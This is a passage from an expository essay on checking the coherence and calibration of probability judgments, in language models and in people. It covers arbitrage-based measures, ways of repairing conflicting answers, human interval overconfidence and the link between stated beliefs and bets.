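The general definition needs a list of events with stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and a list of the outcomes that these events can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent's stake on event i is bᵢ, which is negative when the opponent sells. The arbitrage profit is the best gain the opponent can guarantee:

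- maximum over b, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

It is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where π is a probability distribution over the outcomes:

- minimum over π of the maximum over i of |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ|

This is the smallest ε such that changing each answer by at most ε can make them all coherent. Finding it is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly because the goal and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are ε and the probabilities πⱼ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The program minimises ε while keeping each event's probability under π within ε of the stated one.

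For the bridge, the constraints require the three coherent probabilities to be at least 0.12 − ε, 0.90 − ε and 0.15 − ε. Adding these up gives 1 ≥ 1.17 − 3ε, so ε is at least 0.057. Lowering every answer by that amount gives 6.3%, 84.3% and 9.3%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. This distance always equals the largest gain the opponent can guarantee with a total stake of 1. If some coherent set lies within ε of every price, the opponent's expected gain under that set's probabilities is at most ε, and a guaranteed gain can't exceed an expected one. Andrews and Sarkar show by a standard duality argument that the opponent can always reach this limit.

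*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces measures based on arbitrage profit to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003. Adding an event to the list of questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so two models can be compared only on the same list.

Arbitrage profit is also the same for a 7-point gap anywhere on the scale, which is a drawback for percentiles. A model that gives an event 5% and then 12% has an arbitrage profit of 0.035, the same as a model that gives 50% and then 57%, even though the first model has more than doubled its estimate. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic version that is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Their formula for an event and its opposite gives the first contradiction a score of 0.016 and the second 0.005. Their threshold for failing is 0.01, about the score for giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

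### Is the gap just noise?

Even a model that answers from one coherent distribution can fail a check, because models round numbers and vary from run to run. If a model rounds every probability to a whole percentage point, each answer is at most half a point away from a coherent one, so rounding can create an arbitrage profit of at most 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which lowers the limit to 0.00005. Rounding to the nearest five points raises the limit to 0.025, which is less than half the arbitrage profit available from the bridge answers.

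Rounding the ends of a range can cause a larger error. Suppose the model's belief is a bell curve with a 90% interval from 15 to 85 weeks, but the model writes "20 to 80". About 16% of the probability lies outside the written range instead of 10%, so rounding would explain 6 of the 17 percentage points.

Random variation could explain the whole gap if the experimenter asked each question only once. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the standard deviation of the probabilities averaged nearly 10 percentage points across versions of GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. If the two tail answers varied that much independently, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and a gap of 17 points would not be unusual. If the experimenter averaged 20 replies to each tail question, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 3 points, and chance would be a poor explanation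 for the gap.

The experimenter should average the answers before computing the arbitrage profit. Noise pushes the total probability above 100% in some runs and below it in others, and an opponent can profit from either error, so averaging the profits would make a noisy but coherent model look incoherent.

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers doesn't reduce contradictions if the model always gives the same reply. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly. The contradictions between answers were therefore mostly not random, although they could still have depended on how the questions were worded.

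Potash's method separates the effect of wording from a lasting contradiction. It puts the same questions in three wordings and records the gap r between the two answers that should agree. For item i in wording k, the model of the data is rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ, where μᵢ is the lasting gap and e is an effect of wording with variance σ². An average over three wordings still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, so the method subtracts it:

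- (size of the lasting gap)² = average over items of (mean gap of item i)² − σ²/3

Suppose three wordings of the bridge questions give gaps of 17, 11 and 14 points. The mean is 14 and the variance is 9, so the formula gives 196 − 3 = 193, which is a lasting gap of about 14 points. If the gaps were 17, −15 and 1, the mean would be 1 and the variance 256, so the formula would give a negative result, which counts as zero. A single item gives only a rough estimate, so Potash pools many items.

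GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap in Potash's test, 0.26 in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. After the correction, the lasting part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Averaging over several wordings should therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

### Fitting one distribution to conflicting answers

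If a gap remains after these controls, anyone who needs a single forecast has to change at least one of the answers. The simplest repair is to move to the nearest coherent set, which for the bridge is 6.3%, 84.3% and 9.3%. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give a strong reason to do this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that forecasters expect to be lowest when they report their real probabilities. Predd and colleagues proved that under any continuous rule of this kind, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. If the penalty is the sum of the squared errors of the three bridge answers, the repair lowers it by about 0.01 whether the work takes less than 20 weeks, more than 80 or something in between.

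The nearest coherent set depends on how we measure distance. With a logarithmic penalty, the nearest set for the bridge is 7.2%, 83.7% and 9.1%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is only one nearest set.

Getting a median or a new 90% interval from these three numbers requires fitting a curve. According to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), the usual practice is to choose a family of curves and minimise the squared differences between the stated cumulative probabilities and those of the curve. If the model gave 20 and 80 weeks as its 5th and 95th percentiles, it has given two probabilities for a repair of less than 20 weeks (5% and 12%) and two for a repair of at most 80 weeks (95% and 85%). The best-fitting curve passes halfway between each pair, at 8.5% for 20 weeks and 90% for 80 weeks.

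A bell curve through these points has a median of 51 weeks and a 90% interval from 14 to 88. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, passes through the same points with a median of 41 weeks and an interval from 17 to 97. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows the same difficulty with a human expert, whose imprecise judgments fit three differently shaped curves. Asking the model for its median in a separate conversation would help choose between the two curves.

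Percentiles in the wrong order need a different repair, such as the rearrangement method in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007), which amounts to sorting the values. If a model gives 45 weeks as its 25th percentile and 40 weeks as its median, sorting makes 40 the 25th percentile and 45 the median.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a group of human experts hears what the fitted distribution implies and gives feedback that shapes the final version. An experimenter could likewise tell a model that its answers imply a range of 14 to 88 weeks and ask whether it would change any of them. The revised answers may give a better forecast, but they come from joint elicitation, so they can't show whether the separate answers agreed.

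### What passing and failing leave open

A model that follows a fixed formula, like the earlier one that gave 79, 80 and 81 for every 25-year-old man, can pass every check. So can a dogmatist, such as Andrews and Sarkar's example of someone certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Andrews notes that if a set of answers is coherent, no further test of the same answers can reject it as irrational. Further evidence has to come from new questions or from outcomes.

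Extreme answers also make some checks too easy to pass. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on two-step questions. The model's confidence in the full answer should never exceed its confidence in the second step once it has been told the answer to the first. Its confidence scores were close to 100% for nearly everything, and they broke this rule only 4.9% of the time. Measuring confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled replies instead raised the violation rate to 31%.

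As Matta and colleagues explain, a failed check shows that the model lacks coherent beliefs or that its answers don't report its beliefs faithfully, but not which. If the bridge model really expects a 10% chance of a repair outside its range, its tail answers are wrong. If it expects a 27% chance, its range is too narrow. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and replacing the answers with the nearest coherent set spreads the correction evenly without identifying which answers were wrong.

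There is no general rule about which of two conflicting answers to trust, even when the truth is known. Potash compared direct probabilities with probabilities rebuilt from answers to several smaller questions. Where the two clearly disagreed, the rebuilt probability was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers had the smaller average error. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show which answer was closer to the model's belief.

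### What coherence can prove about calibration

Measuring calibration normally requires outcomes, but contradictory answers can sometimes prove miscalibration without them. Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for many bridge repairs, and its separately stated probabilities for the two tails average 12% and 15%. Each repair must fall below, inside or above its range, so the real frequencies add up to 100%. The stated probabilities add up to 117%, so regardless of the outcomes, their errors must total at least 17 points, an average of about 5.7 points for each of the three probabilities.

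*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that, if the answers take finitely many values, the largest calibration error that anyone can prove without knowing the outcomes equals the largest average profit that a bettor can guarantee whatever the outcomes. The bettor must set the stake on each question using only the model's answer to that question.

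A bettor gains nothing from a model whose answers are always coherent, however badly calibrated it is, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the model is calibrated. Kato also proves that you can't tell from the answers alone which question the model got wrong. The bridge model's ranges may contain the truth only 73% of the time while its tail probabilities are right, or the ranges may be right and the tail probabilities too high.

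Deciding which answer is wrong therefore requires an outside assumption. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one of two forecasters is calibrated. In its example, this forecaster always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling, while the other says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, which averages 40%. The two averages can't both be right, so the second forecaster's predictions must be corrected. Kong and colleagues used base models as the trusted forecasters to correct the instruction-tuned versions of three families of 8-billion-parameter models. This reduced expected calibration error by over 40% on common benchmarks without any answer keys.

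Contradictions that cancel out on average are much weaker evidence of miscalibration. In the earlier example of healthy and sick people, both sets of answers were calibrated even though no pair added up to 100%. The average size of the contradictions therefore doesn't measure ordinary calibration error.

Kato gives a case where the distance from coherence can be compared exactly with the provable calibration error. A model answers "How likely is A?" and "How likely is not-A?" with four equally common pairs: 0% and 50%, 100% and 50%, 0% and 75%, 100% and 25%. The average distance from coherence is 3/16 per answer, but the provable calibration error is only 1/16. No larger error can be proved because A might happen exactly when the first answer is 100%. In that case, all the first answers are right, and the two answers of 50% are calibrated because not-A happens in one of those two cases. Only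 the 75% and the 25% are wrong, by 25 points each, which averages 1/16 over the eight answers.

The provable error can also jump when the answers barely change. For the first two pairs alone it is zero, but changing the two 50% answers to 49.9% and 50.1% raises it to just over 0.25, because answers that differ must each match their own frequency. Rounding to whole percentages brings it back to zero. Kato addresses this with a smaller but steadier bound, in which the bettor's stakes can change only gradually with the price. In tests on sorting texts into topics, this bound was above zero in all seven combinations of predictor and data set that reached the final stage, ranging from 0.029 for Jev, a commercial decision model, to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B.

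Making answers coherent can worsen their calibration, as Kato shows. In the example of the healthy and sick people, the model gives a healthy person an 80% chance of reaching 80 and a 50% chance of dying before then. The nearest coherent answers are 65% and 35%. Switching to them lowers the expected squared error over both questions, as the theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees. But 80% of the healthy people reach 80, so a model that was perfectly calibrated on each question is now 15 percentage points off on both.

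## Do people report different uncertainty when the question takes a different form?

People fail the same kinds of checks. When psychologists ask people for a range with a 90% chance of containing some unknown number, the ranges are usually far too narrow, and how narrow depends on how they ask. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that these ranges typically contain the true value about half the time.

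In the classic experiment, published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa explained percentiles to their participants in detail and asked them for several percentiles of ten quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in 1965. The range from someone's 25th percentile to their 75th should contain the truth half the time. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, report that only about 33% of these ranges did. Alpert and Raiffa then gave some participants extensive feedback and begged them to "Admit what you don't know!", which raised the share to 43%.

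A figure like 33% has two possible explanations. The participants may have believed that the truth lay in those narrow ranges, in which case they accurately reported overconfident beliefs. Or they may have been less sure than their ranges implied. We can't tell which from coverage alone, but asking about the same quantities in another form can help.

### Giving a percentile and judging the odds

The closest human precedent for the over/under question is Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked one group for either the 10th or the 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They then asked a second group for the odds that the first group's median answer for each quantity exceeded the true value.

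The values in the second task were therefore medians of different people's answers, not any one person's 50th percentile. Suppose the median answer for the 10th percentile of the distance was 1,500 miles (an invented figure). Half of the percentile group gave 1,500 or less, which implies that they saw at least a 10% chance that the truth was below 1,500. The other half gave 1,500 or more, which implies a chance of 10% or less. If the people judging odds had similar beliefs, their median answer should also have been 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 against. Their actual median was 3 to 1 against, or 25%.

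The group that gave percentiles was overconfident, and the group that judged odds was underconfident. Events to which the percentile group had in effect given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The odds group gave its events an average chance of 34%, and they happened 26% of the time. Block and Harper also expressed the same results as ranges. The percentile group's 80% ranges contained the truth in 52% of cases. For the odds group, 34% in each tail leaves a 32% range, which would have contained the truth in 48% of cases.

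Tversky and Kahneman explained both errors by anchoring, which means starting from some value and adjusting too little. A person asked for a percentile starts from a best guess, while a person asked for odds starts from 50–50. The experiment shows that the form of the question changed the answers by a lot, but it doesn't show which group came closer to saying what it believed. It also doesn't show how people would judge their own stated medians, since nobody judged a value in the middle of their own distribution.

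Block and Harper tested the anchoring explanation directly. If people start from an unspoken best guess, making them write it down first should leave their ranges just as narrow or make them narrower. In five experiments, 512 students and local residents gave ranges for quantities, mostly unfamiliar ones such as the area of Singapore. Some wrote down a best guess first, and some saw another participant's guess. The table shows how often the ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the true value.

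| What participants did before giving a range | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 34–35% |
| Wrote down their own best guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| Read another participant's best guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |
| Thought of a best guess without writing it down | not tested | 35% |

Writing down a guess improved coverage, which a simple anchoring theory can't explain. Other people's guesses pulled the middle of the range towards them, as anchors would, but didn't reliably make the range narrower than when participants saw no guess. In the last experiment, some participants also rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.5 for those who had written a guess, 4.3 for those who hadn't, and 5.1 for those who had read someone else's. Block and Harper suggest that the difficulty of producing a number makes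 people notice how little they know. If so, coverage improved at least partly because people changed their view of their own knowledge, and not because they reported their earlier view more accurately.

The two columns are also similar. The 90% ranges contained the true value no more often than the 50% ranges did, and in both groups the upper end was typically three to five times the lower end. If a person's belief is lognormal and the upper end of their 50% range is four times the lower end, the upper end of their 90% range should be about 29 times the lower end. The groups were different people and some of the questions may have differed, but it is hard to believe that the ranges were percentiles of similar distributions. The participants seem to have given a range that felt reasonable and paid little attention to the percentage.

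### One range, two bounds, or two bounds and a median

In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared three ways of asking for what should be the same 80% interval. For the date of a historical event, the prompts had these forms:

- **One range:** "I am 80% sure that this happened between __ and __."
- **Two bounds:** one prompt for a date that the person was 90% sure the event came after, and another for a date that they were 90% sure it came before.
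- **Two bounds and a median:** the same two prompts, plus "I think it is equally likely that this happened after or before __."

Each one-sided bound leaves 10% of the probability beyond it, so a well-calibrated person's intervals should contain the truth 80% of the time in every format. According to an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, intervals given as single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, and those given as pairs of bounds 57%. Also asking for a median improved calibration. The samples were small by current standards, and one experiment had 33 University of Chicago students.

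If people's errors follow a bell curve, 80% intervals that contain the true answer 39% of the time are about 40% as wide as they should be, and those that contain it 57% of the time are about 62% as wide. Soll and Klayman concluded that people's intervals were in some cases only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

They also showed that coverage can be too low even when the average width is right. Suppose half of someone's 80% intervals are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. With bell-curve errors, the narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, which averages 71%. The wide intervals gain less coverage than the narrow ones lose because most of the probability is near the centre. So someone with calibrated beliefs who turns them into numbers erratically would look overconfident. Soll and Klayman found that this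 effect was real, but that the main problem was that intervals were systematically too narrow.

*The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) summarizes Soll and Klayman's explanation for why two prompts produce a wider interval than one. In their account, each bound makes people search their memory again. People think of reasons why an event might have been early when they look for an early date, and of other reasons when they look for a late one. The two bounds would then rest on more evidence than the single range does. They may describe a better belief, formed while answering, but the coverage figures don't show that they describe the original belief more accurately.

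### Producing an interval and judging one

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and colleagues studied a larger change of format, giving people an interval and asking for its probability instead of asking for an interval with a given probability. According to the summary in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), people who produce 90% intervals make them too narrow, but other people judge those same intervals less than 90% likely to contain the truth. This is the interval check from the previous section applied to people, and they fail it in the same direction as the bridge model, whose range was too narrow for the probabilities it gave to the tails.

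In 2004 Winman, Hansson and Juslin built a method on this result, called adaptive interval assessment. The experimenter picks a target such as 90%, shows an interval around a starting value, and asks how likely the interval is to contain the true value. For the bridge repair, the person might see "40 to 60 weeks" and answer 50%. The experimenter then shows a wider interval, perhaps 30 to 70 weeks, and continues until the person's answer reaches 90%. This is like finding a median by moving the threshold of a bet, except that the person states a probability at every step. Haran and colleagues report that the resulting intervals were less overconfident than intervals that people produced directly.

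However, the benefit disappeared when the same people went back to producing ordinary intervals, which were as narrow as ever. If the procedure had made people less sure of what they knew, their later intervals should have been wider too. It seems more likely that the two formats led people to report similar beliefs as different numbers.

Judging a given interval may avoid the special narrowness of intervals that people produce themselves, but probability judgments aren't always well calibrated either. Mandelkern's essay explains that when people rate their confidence in their answers to hard tests, fewer than 90% of the answers they are 90% sure of are right. But in Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, the people who judged odds were too cautious.

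### Dividing the whole range into bins

Haran and colleagues went further by dividing all the possible values into bins and asking participants to give each bin a probability, with a total of 100%. The researchers then computed a 90% interval by starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours until the total reached 90%, counting part of the last bin if necessary.

In their first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats. The intervals computed from bins contained the actual temperature 88% of the time. Ordinary 90% intervals and the ranges between people's 5th and 95th percentiles each contained it 74% of the time. In the second experiment, 116 people recruited online predicted the temperature in Washington, DC. The rates were 74% for bins and 29% for ordinary intervals, a much larger gap than in the first experiment.

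These percentages come from many people predicting nearly the same thing. The actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F in the first experiment and between 31°F and 40°F in the second. A warm or cold month would have moved every participant's result in the same direction, so the percentages are weaker evidence about general calibration than the same number of answers about unrelated quantities would be. The comparison between formats is more reliable, because everyone faced similar weather.

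The width of the computed intervals in the second experiment also depended on the range of temperatures offered and the number of bins. When the bins were 10 degrees wide, though, the intervals were about 33 degrees wide whether the scale covered 100 degrees or 200. This suggests that the width of the intervals depended mainly on the size of the bins. If people were reporting a distribution they already had in mind, bin size should have made little difference.

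In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons suspected that bins widen intervals because people who see ten boxes may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even those for outcomes they consider impossible. To test this, they had participants make a prediction and either fill in bins, give a 90% interval or do neither. The prediction came first in some studies and second in others. All participants then rated how likely their prediction was to be close to the truth, so confidence was measured in the same way for everyone.

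Over ten preregistered studies with about 11,000 participants, filling in the bins usually made people slightly more confident, though Hu and Simmons had expected it to make them less confident. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average they gave themselves a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Filling in the bins raised the stated chance by about 4 percentage points compared with doing neither task. In two later studies with basketball games, the increase was about 5 points.

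The same studies mostly reproduced the earlier finding that intervals computed from bins are wider than the ones people give directly. Wider intervals are compatible with greater confidence in a prediction. Someone can put most of the probability near their prediction and spread a little over distant outcomes, which raises the probability they give to being nearly right but also widens the 90% interval. Hu and Simmons tested which part of the task raised confidence by asking some people only to tick the ranges they thought possible. In the basketball studies, ticking ranges had no significant effect, whereas assigning probabilities increased confidence whether or not people had ticked ranges first. People may have noticed that they had put most of the probability near their prediction and concluded that the prediction was right.

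Among the people who did both tasks in the basketball studies, 62% and 65% gave some probability to a range they had not ticked as possible a page earlier. Hu and Simmons think the format leads people to assign probability to outcomes they don't believe are possible. The bins may also have made people reconsider, as Haran and colleagues intended. Haran and colleagues' main evidence for a lasting change was that people who had used bins later gave wider ordinary intervals. But Hu and Simmons could not reproduce that result in a cleaner test.

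### Years or probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

Question format also affects answers outside the laboratory. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years. Answers in both formats are points on the same cumulative distribution.

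The median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years among researchers who gave years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance of arrival within 40 years at a median of 30%. If the groups had the same beliefs, the second figure should also have been 50%, for the same reason that Tversky and Kahneman's second group should have given odds of 9 to 1. Asking for probabilities therefore lowered the estimate by 20 percentage points. Grace reported that it also led to later forecasts for most of the specific tasks and occupations in the survey.

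Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves into a single forecast, a 50% chance of arrival within 45 years. That figure combines answers from two question formats that gave different results, so a survey with a different mix of formats would have given a different date for the same beliefs. The forecasts are now dated, but the comparison of formats doesn't depend on whether they were right.

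Wording can matter even more than the choice between years and probabilities. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues again asked about machines that could do every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked other respondents about the full automation of every occupation, and that combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify by any difference between the two events.

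Anchoring on even odds can't explain the gap between years and probabilities, because it would have pulled the probabilities towards 50%, and the median was 30%. Perhaps asking for a year invites people to take the arrival for granted and imagine when it will happen, while asking for a probability reminds them that it may not happen within the given time. The survey can't confirm this, and it has no third measure, such as the researchers' career plans or investments, to show which answer was closer to what they believed.

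### Why are people's intervals too narrow?

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) attribute narrow intervals to how few examples people can recall at once. Suppose someone estimating a city's population thinks of four similar cities and uses the smallest and largest populations as the ends of a 90% interval. If all five cities are drawn at random from the same set, the unknown city is equally likely to have any of the five ranks by size. It is the smallest or largest two times out of five, so the interval contains the truth only 60% of the time. With n remembered values, the coverage is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so reaching 90% takes 19 values.

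When someone else supplies the interval, a person can use the same four cities to give a much better answer, by counting how many of the four fall inside it. This share is right on average, though often wrong in a single case. A small sample therefore leads people to produce narrow intervals but does not generally bias their judgment of a given interval, which fits the difference between the two formats.

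This theory also fits a puzzling result about experts. McKenzie and colleagues compared information technology professionals with students at the University of California, San Diego, on questions about both the industry and the university. People who knew more about a subject gave intervals that were better centred but also narrower, so their intervals contained the true answer no more often than those of people who knew less. If experts also work from a handful of examples, better examples would centre their intervals closer to the truth but would also be more alike, which would narrow the intervals and leave coverage about the same.

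Block and Harper's results are harder to reconcile with this theory. Someone who remembers four values could use the middle two as the ends of a 50% interval, which would contain the truth 20% of the time. The theory in this simple form therefore predicts that the coverage of 50% and 90% intervals will differ by 40 percentage points, but Block and Harper found almost no difference.

A preference for informative answers would explain that result better. In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued that people trade accuracy against usefulness when they give a range. A contractor who says that a repair will take between two weeks and three years is very likely to be right, but the answer is of little use to the customer. If people choose a range narrow enough to be useful, the percentage in the instructions may hardly affect its width. The range is then a poor record of what they believe, because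 they have deliberately or habitually left out outcomes they know are possible. This preference does little to explain why writing down a best guess improves coverage, or why people become more confident after filling in bins.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied another difficulty, that of combining two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose you have to guess the commuting time of a random worker in Austin. Commuting times vary between workers, and you don't know exactly how they vary. Your probabilities should reflect both facts, so they should be more spread out than your best guess at the distribution of times in the city.

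For example, suppose you think the most common category of commuting time contains 42% of workers, and you are 60% sure that this category is 15 to 29 minutes. If it isn't, you think 15 to 29 minutes contains 25% of workers. The chance that a random worker commutes for 15 to 29 minutes is then 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 35%. This chance can't be more than 42%, however sure you are of the category, and any doubt lowers it.

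In their third experiment, Soll and colleagues tested this with 960 people who had passed a short mathematics test. They asked half of them what share of people fell in the most common category, whichever that was. The other half picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person belonged to it. The average answers were almost the same, at 42% and 41%, but the actual figures were 41% for the most common category and 28% for the categories that people picked. On average, participants accurately estimated how common the largest category was, but made no allowance for the chance that they had picked the wrong one.

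The participants were at least partly aware of their ignorance. Among those who also rated their confidence in identifying the category, people who were "not at all confident" gave probabilities about 14 percentage points lower than the shares stated by people with the same rating, which is the right direction. But among those who were "extremely confident", the probabilities were about 15 points higher than the shares, which no consistent set of beliefs allows. Soll and colleagues think that people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them, so feeling knowledgeable offsets some of the uncertainty that comes from variation in the world.

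Another of their experiments supports the same point with whole distributions. They told 284 of 594 participants the median for each question, such as the median income in a city, and had everyone assign probabilities to bins. Participants who knew the median placed their distributions more accurately, but their distributions were no more concentrated than the others', even though people with less information should have spread their probability more widely.

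In *Wide of the Mark*, a 2015 study by Moore, Carter and Yang, people judged the outcomes of chance devices with known odds, such as a board on which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into a slot. The distributions they gave were wider than the real ones, but their intervals still contained too few outcomes because they were centred in the wrong place. So low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that people think the world is more predictable than it is.

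The evidence suggests that several of these explanations are partly right. Anchoring on an unspoken best guess is the weakest as a complete explanation. Small samples explain most clearly why producing an interval differs from judging one, while Soll and colleagues best explain why people who admit their ignorance still give narrow distributions. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes the psychologist Jon Baron, who doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently, because he considers the problem psychological.

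### Better coverage or a better report of the belief?

An experimenter could raise coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, by doubling the width of every interval, but would learn nothing more about what the participants believe. To show that a question format elicits beliefs more accurately, the experimenter needs other evidence of those beliefs, such as a later judgment or a choice.

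For most of these improvements, there is no sign that the new answers were closer to what people believed. Soll and Klayman's two bounds raised coverage from 39% to 57%, and Haran and colleagues' bins raised it from 74% to 88%, but neither figure shows that the wider intervals matched people's beliefs better. Most people in the basketball studies put probability on outcomes they had just left out as impossible, which is some evidence that the bins did not bring answers closer to their beliefs. Writing down a best guess widened people's intervals but also lowered their opinion of their own ability, which suggests that it changed their beliefs.

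The disagreement between produced and judged intervals is more informative about reporting. When people judge a 90% interval as less than 90% likely to contain the true value, they disagree with its label. This is still indirect evidence about any one person's belief, because the judges were usually not the people who produced the interval. Soll and colleagues' third experiment gives more direct evidence of where the error arises. People had low confidence that they had picked the right category, but their probabilities only partly reflected this doubt.

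Only Hu and Simmons directly compare reported uncertainty with a choice. In their football study, participants could bet a 20-cent bonus that their prediction would be within five points of the result. Their willingness to bet correlated at 0.28 with their confidence ratings and stated probabilities. Its correlation with the width of their 90% intervals was only −0.05 for intervals they gave directly and −0.11 for intervals computed from bins. The format that produced wider intervals therefore predicted betting much less well than a plain question about confidence did. Some of the plain question's advantage may come from asking about the same event as the bet, a prediction within five points, whereas the interval covered the whole range of scores. Even a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation in betting unexplained.

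## Do people bet in line with the beliefs they state?

In Hu and Simmons' football study, fans' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether they would bet. Economists have tested the link between stated beliefs and choices more often, usually with games in which a player's earnings depend on what someone else does. They ask players what they expect their opponents to do, often pay for accurate answers, and check whether each player's move was the best response, meaning the move with the highest expected payoff given the stated belief.

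In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) had 55 people choose one of four labelled boxes. They won €7 if their box differed from the one chosen by a random participant in an earlier experiment, so the best response was the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. They also stated how likely it was that the person had chosen each box. When a single box had the lowest stated probability, they picked it 68.4% of the time. Risk aversion can't explain the other choices, because there was only one prize.

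Wolff and Folli also list the rates from seven earlier studies. The lowest is 52%, from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), and the highest is 89%, from Manski and Neri's hide-and-seek game. Nyarko and Schotter found 75% in a game that pairs of players repeated 60 times. These rates are hard to compare directly, because someone who chooses at random between two options will pick the best response half the time. The last column of the table therefore shows what share of choices must have followed the stated belief if the rest were random.

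| Experiment | Options | Best responses | Share that followed the stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 58% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used 14 different games, which each person played once. They concluded that people saw the games differently when choosing moves than when stating beliefs, and that the stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the moves. Stated beliefs still contain a lot of information about choices. According to Schotter and Trevino's 2013 survey, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Nyarko and Schotter's players chose the best response to their stated beliefs almost twice as often as the best response to beliefs calculated from their opponents' past moves.

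### One uncertain belief, two different answers

A person can be inconsistent without misreporting anything. Wolff and Folli give the example of someone who accepts a bet on a football team because they put its chances at 60%. On the way home, the person thinks about an injured player and lowers the estimate to 33%, despite having learned nothing new. In Wolff and Folli's model, people have a range of possible probabilities in mind and draw a new one each time they need it.

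Suppose there are two options, and a person's choice and stated belief each come from an independent draw from the same underlying belief. Each draw has a chance ε of favouring a different option from the person's average belief. The choice and the stated belief agree if both draws favour the same option, which has a probability of (1 − ε)² + ε². If ε is 20%, they agree only 68% of the time.

To test this, Wolff and Folli asked 58 other people for their probabilities twice in each of six rounds, with a seven-second pause and no new information in between. Thirty of the 58 changed their answer about which box was least likely in at least half of their rounds. The experimenters had said they were interested in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged this. However, people whose choice had matched their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to name the same box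 again, as the model predicts.

With a language model, an experimenter can average out this kind of variation by repeating each question in new conversations. That is hard to do with people, because they remember their earlier answers.

### Simple counts and matching probabilities

How a question is asked can also affect how well people understand it. *Simple Belief Elicitation* (Schlag and Tremewan, 2020) compared two paid methods in a game with a safe option and a risky one. The risky option paid one and a half times as much as the safe one if the player's partner also chose it, and nothing otherwise. In the frequency method, participants guessed how many of 20 random participants had chosen the risky option, and won a prize if they got the exact number. In the Karni method, they gave the probability that one random participant had chosen it, and were paid under the matching-probability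 scheme to reward honest answers. Each method had 84 participants.

| | Frequency question | Karni method |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the instructions and answer | 56 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Answers of exactly one half | 5% | 27% |
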